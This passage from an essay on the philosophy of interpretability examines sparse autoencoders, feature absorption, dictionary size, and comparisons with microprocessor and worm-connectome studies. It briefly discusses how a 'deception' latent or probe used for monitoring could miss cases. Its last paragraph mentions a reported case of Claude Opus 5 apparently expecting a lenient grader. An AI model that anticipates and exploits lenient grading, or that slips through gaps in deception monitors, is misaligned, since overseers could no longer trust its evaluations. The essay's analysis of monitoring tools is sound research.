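Suppose that replacing Texas with California works on 180 of the 200 questions. The researcher then knows that changing those latents can change the answer, but she doesn't know whether "Texas" is a unit of the network or of the dictionary she used to describe the network. A larger dictionary might have one latent for Texan cities and another for Texan politics, and replacing both might work just as well. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about whether scientists discover or choose the patterns they explain.

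### The melting point of lead

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) argue that nobody observes that lead melts at 327 degrees C, which a well-known book gives as an example of a law about things people can observe. An experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor is never quite as hot as the lead, and she can't tell exactly when the melting begins, so her readings vary.

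Say she gets 327.1, 327.8, 327.4, 327.9 and 327.3. If many small, independent causes push the readings up as often as down, the average of the readings is a good estimate of the melting point. Here it is 327.5, with a standard error of about 0.15, although none of the readings was 327.5.

Bogen and Woodward call the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon, a stable effect that scientists infer from data. A theory of lead's molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but not why the fourth reading was 327.9, because that also depended on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the experimenter's eyesight.

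Bogen and Woodward expect different procedures to detect the same phenomenon, even if the data look nothing alike. One of their examples is weak neutral currents, which CERN found in photographs and Fermilab found in records from electronic detectors. They say scientists will suspect an artifact if an alleged phenomenon shows up in only one specialised body of data, or changes greatly with the details of the procedure. Woodward (1989) adds that this suspicion mainly concerns phenomena. An experimenter may doubt that lead melts at 327.5 degrees without doubting that her thermometer showed 327.9.

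### McAllister's objection

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, objects that any data set contains infinitely many patterns. Each is a way of writing the data as

data = pattern + noise.

A horizontal line at 327.5 degrees fits the five lead readings with noise of up to 0.4 degrees, and a wavy curve can fit them with none. The curve describes a melting point that varies, as if it depended on something nobody has identified. Bogen and Woodward believe that phenomena exist in the world independently of what investigators decide, but McAllister finds nothing in the data that marks one pattern as the real one. Preferring simple patterns doesn't settle which pattern is real, because somebody still has to decide how simple a pattern must be and how much noise to allow. McAllister concludes that investigators discover patterns but stipulate which of them are phenomena.

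In a passage that McAllister quotes, Woodward says the pattern must be fairly stable and not just an artefact of the detection technique. His *Data and phenomena* (2011) again defends that distinction against its critics. The lead readings show how stability can help. The simplest curve through all five, a polynomial of degree four, predicts 319.6 for the sixth reading, whereas the line predicts about 327.5, so one more measurement will count heavily against at least one of them.

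McAllister answers that infinitely many patterns will also fit the larger data set. That is true, but someone who needs a new curve after every reading has predicted nothing. The line still works with a different thermometer, and whether it does is not up to the person who chose it.

His objection is stronger when several patterns are stable. One scientist may study how nearly constant the melting point is, and another how it changes with air pressure. Both patterns can hold up under new measurements, and the choice between them depends on what each scientist wants to explain. The philosopher Apel likewise defines phenomena as states of affairs that play specific roles in scientific practice.

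### How the sparsity penalty can decide the answer

For an SAE, the activations are the data, the latents summarise them, and a feature of the network would be the phenomenon. Activations don't vary between runs as thermometer readings do, but an SAE still describes them in McAllister's way, as a pattern Df plus a remainder. The researcher chooses the number of latents and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so she helps decide how simple the pattern is and how much noise to allow.

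These choices can determine which units she finds. The two features in an earlier example nearly always occurred together. A more common case is a hierarchy, in which one feature implies another but not the reverse. For example, the word "short" starts with S, but so do many other words.

Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one, which the network uses separately. Suppose a is present whenever b is, and sometimes without it, so that the activation is either a or a + b. Two dictionaries of the same size can rebuild both activations exactly:

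| Activation | Penalty with latents along a and b | Penalty with latents along a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

If 20 per cent of texts contain only a and 5 per cent contain both, the average penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.27 with the merged one. Training therefore favours the merged latent. The loss does not depend on the later layers, so this is true however those layers use a and b.

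To get this saving, the SAE has to keep a's latent inactive whenever b is present. It can do this by reading the activation along a − b, which gives 1 for a and 0 for a + b. The latent still looks like a detector of a, but it misses a in every text that also contains b.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove a version of this result. Their merged direction is a + b itself, which is longer than one, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1 instead of √2. The change can also happen gradually. If the second latent's direction is b plus a share s of a, rescaled to length one, the penalty for a + b is

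(1 − s) + √(1 + s²).

This is 2 when s is 0, about 1.62 when s is 0.5 and about 1.41 when s is 1. Every small step towards merging lowers the penalty, so training has no barrier to cross.

A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it can keep only k latents active at a time. The merged latent uses one of those places instead of two, so training similarly favors merging.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size also changes which features researchers find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three base64 latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

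Chanin and colleagues found a similar split in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase l and another for tokens starting with an uppercase L. To detect splits, they trained probes that could use only a few latents and scored them by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. They counted a split if allowing one more latent raised the score by more than 0.03. Such a split need not mislead anyone, since the two latents together still cover the letter L.

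Absorption is more troublesome because it leaves gaps in what a latent detects. Chanin and colleagues looked for it by asking the model for the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. None of the public Gemma Scope SAEs had latents that matched the probes' performance.

In one SAE, a latent with an F1 of 0.81 seemed to respond to words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active as the first latent usually was, so it added roughly as much along the S direction.

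The researchers then tested whether Gemma used this contribution. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S much more than ablating any other latent did. After they removed the part of the "short" latent that lay along the S direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model was apparently getting the first letter from a part of the latent that its label did not cover.

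To measure how often absorption happened, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that a probe classified correctly while all the latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and had an ablation effect at least 1 point larger than any other latent's. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. The count probably misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, and the method does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the letter's identity to another token.

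"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The same problem could affect a latent labelled "deception". It might respond to most deceptive texts but miss forged invoices, because the SAE has a separate latent for invoices. The texts that activate the "deception" latent most strongly would not reveal the gap.

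### Whether a larger dictionary would help

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a network's "true features". Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The differences between random seeds already count against uniqueness, so Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

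"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete with a method called stitching. It uses eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A latent that carries new information should lower the smaller SAE's error, while one that repeats information should raise it, because the SAE would count the same thing twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest.

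One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smallest SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest SAE therefore seems to have missed some information altogether. Across all eight SAEs, the average error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14.

These results show that the small dictionaries were incomplete. A supporter of Bricken's conjecture could respond by training larger ones, but larger dictionaries have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. With six latents, a dictionary can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If each colour and shape is a perpendicular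 direction of length one, the penalty again falls from 2 to √2. Here the features are independent, and the SAE merges them only because it has enough latents for every combination.

To test for such merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, and used about four for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last part if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature.

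Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of the latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Many of the parts resembled latents in a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. When the researchers replaced each part's direction with the closest one from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's accuracy fell only slightly.

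This is good evidence that many large-dictionary latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence about what the atoms are. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions, and it is also designed to favour sparse descriptions. Even if the direction for "Einstein" can be written as a sum of others, GPT-2 might still use it as a single unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

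### When an SAE can recover known features

Dictionary learning is older than SAEs, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it has only one right answer. Suppose each activation combines at most k features, and any 2k feature directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. If two different combinations of at most k features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. Anyone with the right dictionary could therefore work out which features were active.

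In 2006 Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that the dictionary itself is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its directions, if the data also include enough varied examples of every combination of k features. Hierarchical features violate this condition because if b never occurs without a, the data contain no combination that includes b but not a. A dictionary with a merged latent for a and b then fits the data as well as the true dictionary and represents them more sparsely.

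Even when the conditions hold, an SAE may not find the right dictionary. The search is intractable in the worst case, and an ordinary SAE has to select the active latents in a single step. The theorem also assumes that the data come from sparse features along straight directions, so it can't show that a network has such features.

Tests on artificial data agree with the theory in simple cases. Chanin and colleagues made activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the second feature's latent absorbed the first, but the SAE recovered the two unrelated features. Absorption also occurred when the hierarchy was imperfect. When the second feature occurred without the first 5 per cent of the time, the activation of the first feature's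 latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

Larger tests are less encouraging. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, the SAEs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only about 9 per cent of the features. A researcher who knew only how much variation the SAEs accounted for could not have told how many features they had missed.

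*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. SAEs trained on its artificial data showed several faults that researchers had seen in SAEs trained on language models, including good reconstruction despite poor latents. This makes the artificial data a more believable stand-in for real activations, though two kinds of data can produce the same faults for different reasons.

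*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to calibrate the benchmarks. It trains 35 SAEs of five types, each with 4,096 latents, on data with 16,384 known features. It adds three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, which contains 4,096 of the true directions and always outputs their exact activity. A benchmark meant to reward true features should give the perfect SAE a high score and the damaged ones low scores.

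### Attempts at repair

Matryoshka SAEs, the nested dictionaries described earlier, can discourage absorption. Suppose the smaller dictionary has only the latent for a. When the activation is a + b, keeping that latent active leaves an error of 1, and turning it off leaves an error of 2. With λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the full dictionary's penalty by only about 0.06 but add 1 to the smaller dictionary's error. This protects only the latents in the smaller dictionary, so two features that appear only in the full dictionary can still merge.

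Another approach is to give the SAE a more powerful encoder. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, taking whichever best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it reconstructed activations better by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. They suggest that more flexible encoders can easily overfit.

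*Aligned Training*, also from 2026, makes dictionaries more consistent across seeds. This addresses the lack of uniqueness, but it doesn't prevent a merging error that lowers the loss. Two runs will agree perfectly on such an error if both learn a latent along (a + b)/√2.

### Discovered entities, useful summaries or patterns for a purpose

People who think latents are discovered entities expect dictionaries to converge on the same latents as researchers change the seed, the width and the penalty. They also expect tools without a sparsity penalty to find those latents. An accurate label is not enough to show that a latent is a discovered entity, because SAEs trained on randomised networks also have accurately labelled latents. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied had not converged, which is evidence against Bricken's conjecture, at least for dictionaries up to that size.

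Individual features can have better support than the dictionary as a whole. Chanin and colleagues found the S direction with a probe trained on labelled words. Two SAE latents pointed partly along that direction, and removing it from one of them eliminated that latent's effect on spelling. They treat absorption as an SAE's failure to capture a feature correctly, which makes sense only if there was a feature to capture. Their results are evidence against trusting SAEs, but also some evidence for realism about features.

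Paulo and Belrose regard latents as a useful way of dividing up activations. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. On this view, dictionaries can differ as long as they are useful. The strongest evidence for it would be SAEs of different sizes that each beat simpler methods on some task while still dividing the activations differently. Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement, which is a problem even for this modest view.

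Researchers also have to be careful with labels. *Case Study* points out that calling a latent "deception" suggests that the model has a concept of deception, whereas the usual evidence shows only that the latent is active on texts that people call deceptive. To support a stronger claim, a researcher could check that the latent stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical examples, but *Case Study* says people rarely do this.

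McAllister's argument suggests a third position, though he was not writing about neural networks. A network may contain many real patterns, and the researcher's question determines which ones she should count as features. If she is studying spelling, "starts with S" is a sensible unit, and "short" is one of many words that fit it. If she is studying translation, "short" as a whole may be a better unit. On this view, she can still be wrong about the answer to the question she chooses, just as a scientist who chooses to study air pressure can be wrong about how it affects lead.

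To compare the three positions, researchers could train probes and SAEs of different sizes, intervene on the directions each method found for both tasks, and check the predicted effects on new words. If the methods agreed on the first letter for spelling and on the whole word for translation, the third position would explain the results best. If they agreed on the same units for both tasks, and for other tasks chosen in advance, the results would favour the view that the units are discovered entities. If the methods divided the activations differently even within one task but still made useful predictions, there would be little reason to call their latents more than summaries.

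## Complete access without understanding

Microscopists have never had complete access to what they study, and Hacking's biologist could not be sure that the dark spot she saw was in the cell. An interpretability researcher who runs these comparisons can print every weight and activation exactly, because the network consists of those numbers, but she still doesn't know what they do.

A physicist watches a pendulum to find an equation that describes it, whereas an interpretability researcher already has the equation, which is the network, and has to run experiments to understand it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this a "peculiar reversal of the sciences".

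### Three levels of explanation

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels of explanation for a machine that processes information. Suppose a machine returns 15 when given 5, and 55 when given 10. A computational explanation gives the problem it solves, which is to add the whole numbers from 1 to the number entered. An algorithmic explanation gives the steps. For an input of 10, the machine might add one number at a time, passing through 1, 3, 6 and 10 to reach 55, or it might multiply 10 by 11 and halve the result. An implementation explanation describes the gears or transistors that carry out the steps.

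For a neural network, the implementation is matrix multiplication on computer chips. Researchers know almost everything about it, but they lack an account of the other two levels. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers can compute anything they like about the network's insides, but they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

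Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, a property they call explanatory faithfulness. Matching the outputs is not enough, since both ways of adding up the numbers always give the same answer. Finding 110 with a linear probe would not show which way the machine used, because the probe could get 110 from any layer that contains 55 by doubling it. Even a researcher who can see every number inside the machine needs a way to tell whether the machine or her probe computed a given quantity.

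### What exact access removes and what it leaves

Some old problems do disappear. The researcher's readings don't vary from run to run, her interventions do no lasting damage, and she can repeat any run with one number changed, though her own code can still contain errors.

She also has to choose her units, which might be neurons, attention heads, directions or latents. She has to choose inputs too, because activations exist only for texts that someone has run through the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so even a perfect record of a billion runs covers almost none of them.

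Her third choice is how to describe what she finds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add, crediting Nora Belrose, that the measure of precision is also a choice. A description that is right about 99.9 per cent of conversations may predict typical answers very well but be useless for studying something the model does once in a thousand conversations.

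Exact access to a model may not be enough to explain the product built around it, either. A chatbot may search the web, keep notes or consult other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a feature inside the model may only point to a process elsewhere in such a system.

### Whether an SAE is an instrument

Since people can inspect activations directly, an SAE may be a method of data analysis, like fitting a line to thermometer readings, rather than an instrument. Its result would then be a claim about the data, for example that 60 latents per token account for 85 per cent of the variation in certain activations. Anyone with the activations can check this claim, test the dictionary on new texts and compare it with simpler summaries. Agreement between an SAE and a probe can't reveal a fault in how somebody collected the activations, because both methods analyse the same data.

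Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account suggests the other answer. They hold that a network's features are usually unseen things, distinct from its neurons and weights, that researchers have to posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles. An SAE that detects features would be an instrument, and its users would need the grounds for trust that experimenters need, such as calibration on known features, independent readings and interventions. They would also have to defend its assumptions, which can go beyond features being sparse and lying along straight directions. A TopK SAE, for example, also assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because there is no general way to separate mixed features without them.

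Physicists don't draw a sharp line between instruments and data analysis. Much of the dispute about Weber's bars concerned his computer program, and a Time Projection Chamber needs a computer to produce its pictures. So the support a result needs depends more on what is being claimed than on what the tool is called. "This latent is active on these texts" needs only good data analysis, while "the model is planning to deceive the user" needs all the grounds for trust that an instrument needs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a sensible middle course by treating latents as candidate features until researchers have tested both their meaning and their causal role.

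### A microprocessor examined like a brain

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks what it would take to understand a neural circuit if experimenters could measure all its connections and activity. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried something similar on a real machine.

Jonas and Kording studied the processor from the Apple I. Atari's game console ran on a nearly identical chip. Other researchers had photographed the processor through a light microscope and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run the original games. Jonas and Kording started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in the simulation, recorded every transistor, and applied standard methods from neuroscience. They could check the results because engineers understand the chip completely.

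First they damaged the transistors one at a time and noted whether each game still drew its first frame. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, and another 1,565 were not needed by any game. A further 186 were each essential to only one game, so a neuroscientist might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Suppose that Donkey Kong adds 5 and 7 while starting up and Space Invaders adds 2 and 1. In binary, 101 + 111 involves carrying a digit and 10 + 01 does not. Breaking a transistor that carries digits would therefore stop only Donkey Kong, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the transistor is specific to that game. A researcher who ablates a neural network's components and tests the effects on only a few tasks can make the same mistake.

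Other methods misled in different ways:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors seemed tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
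| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator, which stores results, does affect the registers |

The method closest to an SAE was non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds the activity of all the transistors from a few shared patterns. Jonas and Kording used six. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct but revealed little about how the chip computes. They were also fairly easy to find, since six patterns and 25 known signals allow 150 comparisons. Jonas and Kording say they chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results.

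Jonas and Kording accept much of the objection that a chip is not a brain and that starting up three games is a poor set of experiments. They think the damage tests would have been far more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers have that kind of control over inputs, because they can write two prompts that differ by one word. Jonas and Kording also say that theory would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them. Interpretability researchers are worse off in this respect, because nobody designed the network and they often don't know what to search for.

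The experiment shows that people can have all the data, apply respectable methods, get orderly results and still miss the explanation. It doesn't show that complete access is useless. Nor is the chip beyond human understanding, since students learn how such chips work.

### The wiring of a worm

The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, after tracing the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron micrographs. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Later researchers extended the map to the whole animal.

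Biologists have combined the map with experiments to work out how the worm follows chemical trails and which neurons help it move forwards and backwards. Sensory and motor neurons were easier to explain, because many connect visibly to sense organs or muscles. Interneurons, the neurons in between, are harder to explain. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, reports that the functions of 26 of the 46 interneuron classes remain largely unknown.

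Emmons also used an algorithm to divide the worm's neurons and muscles into ten communities, and he warns that the boundaries depend on the algorithm and on an arbitrary threshold. The algorithm put two neurons in a different community from six apparently related ones, although he thinks their functions probably don't differ. Researchers who use SAEs have the same difficulty when a change in dictionary size splits a latent.

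Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts what neurons do. They activated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded the others' responses. Of 23,433 pairs, 1,310 met their strict standard for a functional connection. Directly wired pairs were more likely to meet it, so the map was informative. But when the researchers simulated the whole network from its wiring, the simulation predicted response strengths less accurately than always guessing the average. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements improved the predictions, but they still matched the measurements poorly.

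Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells, and the wiring diagram leaves this out. In mutant worms that lacked one form of this signalling, the diagram predicted the responses somewhat better.

The worm is a weaker precedent than the chip because its map is incomplete. The map doesn't show how strong many connections are or whether they excite or inhibit, and it omits all signals that travel outside the connections. A neural network's weights leave out nothing comparable. Missing data may explain some of what biologists don't understand about the worm.

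Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe a more encouraging case in fruit flies. Researchers used wiring to divide a type of visual neuron, Dm3, into three subtypes. From the connections alone, they predicted a circuit for seeing shapes and edges, and later recordings from living flies confirmed their predictions about the neurons. The recordings could have proved those predictions wrong, a test that sorting neurons into groups does not provide by itself.

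### How much understanding to expect

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think networks contain explanations that people can extract, because a network that does well on new examples must have learned some regularities. Regularities make short descriptions possible, just as one equation can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that researchers can break networks down into working parts, as biologists do with organisms. One of his examples is a group at OpenAI that traced how an image network assembles lines into curves, then set out to build the same steps into a new network from scratch. This is a demanding test, because nobody can work out which weights to write from a vague explanation.

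But a short description may still be incomprehensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They therefore present their optimism as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The paper gives no argument for either form. The danger is that a network may rely on what the paper calls alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) makes a weaker conjecture, that some description of a network will be shorter than a list of all its weights and activity. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will find that description satisfying.

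Other researchers doubt that there is a single explanation, since several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that the network's own sequence of computations is the one ideal explanation. The network does perform only one sequence of arithmetic, but people can group it into larger steps in many ways. The resulting descriptions may differ only in their level of detail, which does no harm. If two of them predict different results for the same intervention, the difference matters, but an experiment can then eliminate at least one of them.

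A third view is that partial understanding is enough for many purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a critical system needs a precise one. Similarly, Oh and Jin argue that people can reasonably believe a scientific model's predictions because it has a good track record, without knowing why the predictions succeed. A company could trust a deception probe for the same reason.

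This third view has the best support so far, because researchers can measure a probe's track record and nobody has shown that explanatory optimism is true. But a track record is evidence only about conditions like those in which the probe was tested. Companies also want to look inside models to learn how they might behave in situations nobody has tested, and a good track record is not enough for that.

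### Who has the access

Outside researchers often can't get the weights of the strongest models, so they usually study activations in models with public weights, such as Pythia, Gemma and Llama. They then have to assume that a tool that works on those models will also work on stronger ones.

They also can't check a company's readings the way Weber's critics checked his data and program. An outsider who doubts that Claude Opus 5 expected a lenient grader can't apply another tool to the same activations. Anthropic could allow this without releasing the weights by publishing the activations for the transcripts it cites. Others could then train their own probes on those activations, though they still couldn't intervene in the model.
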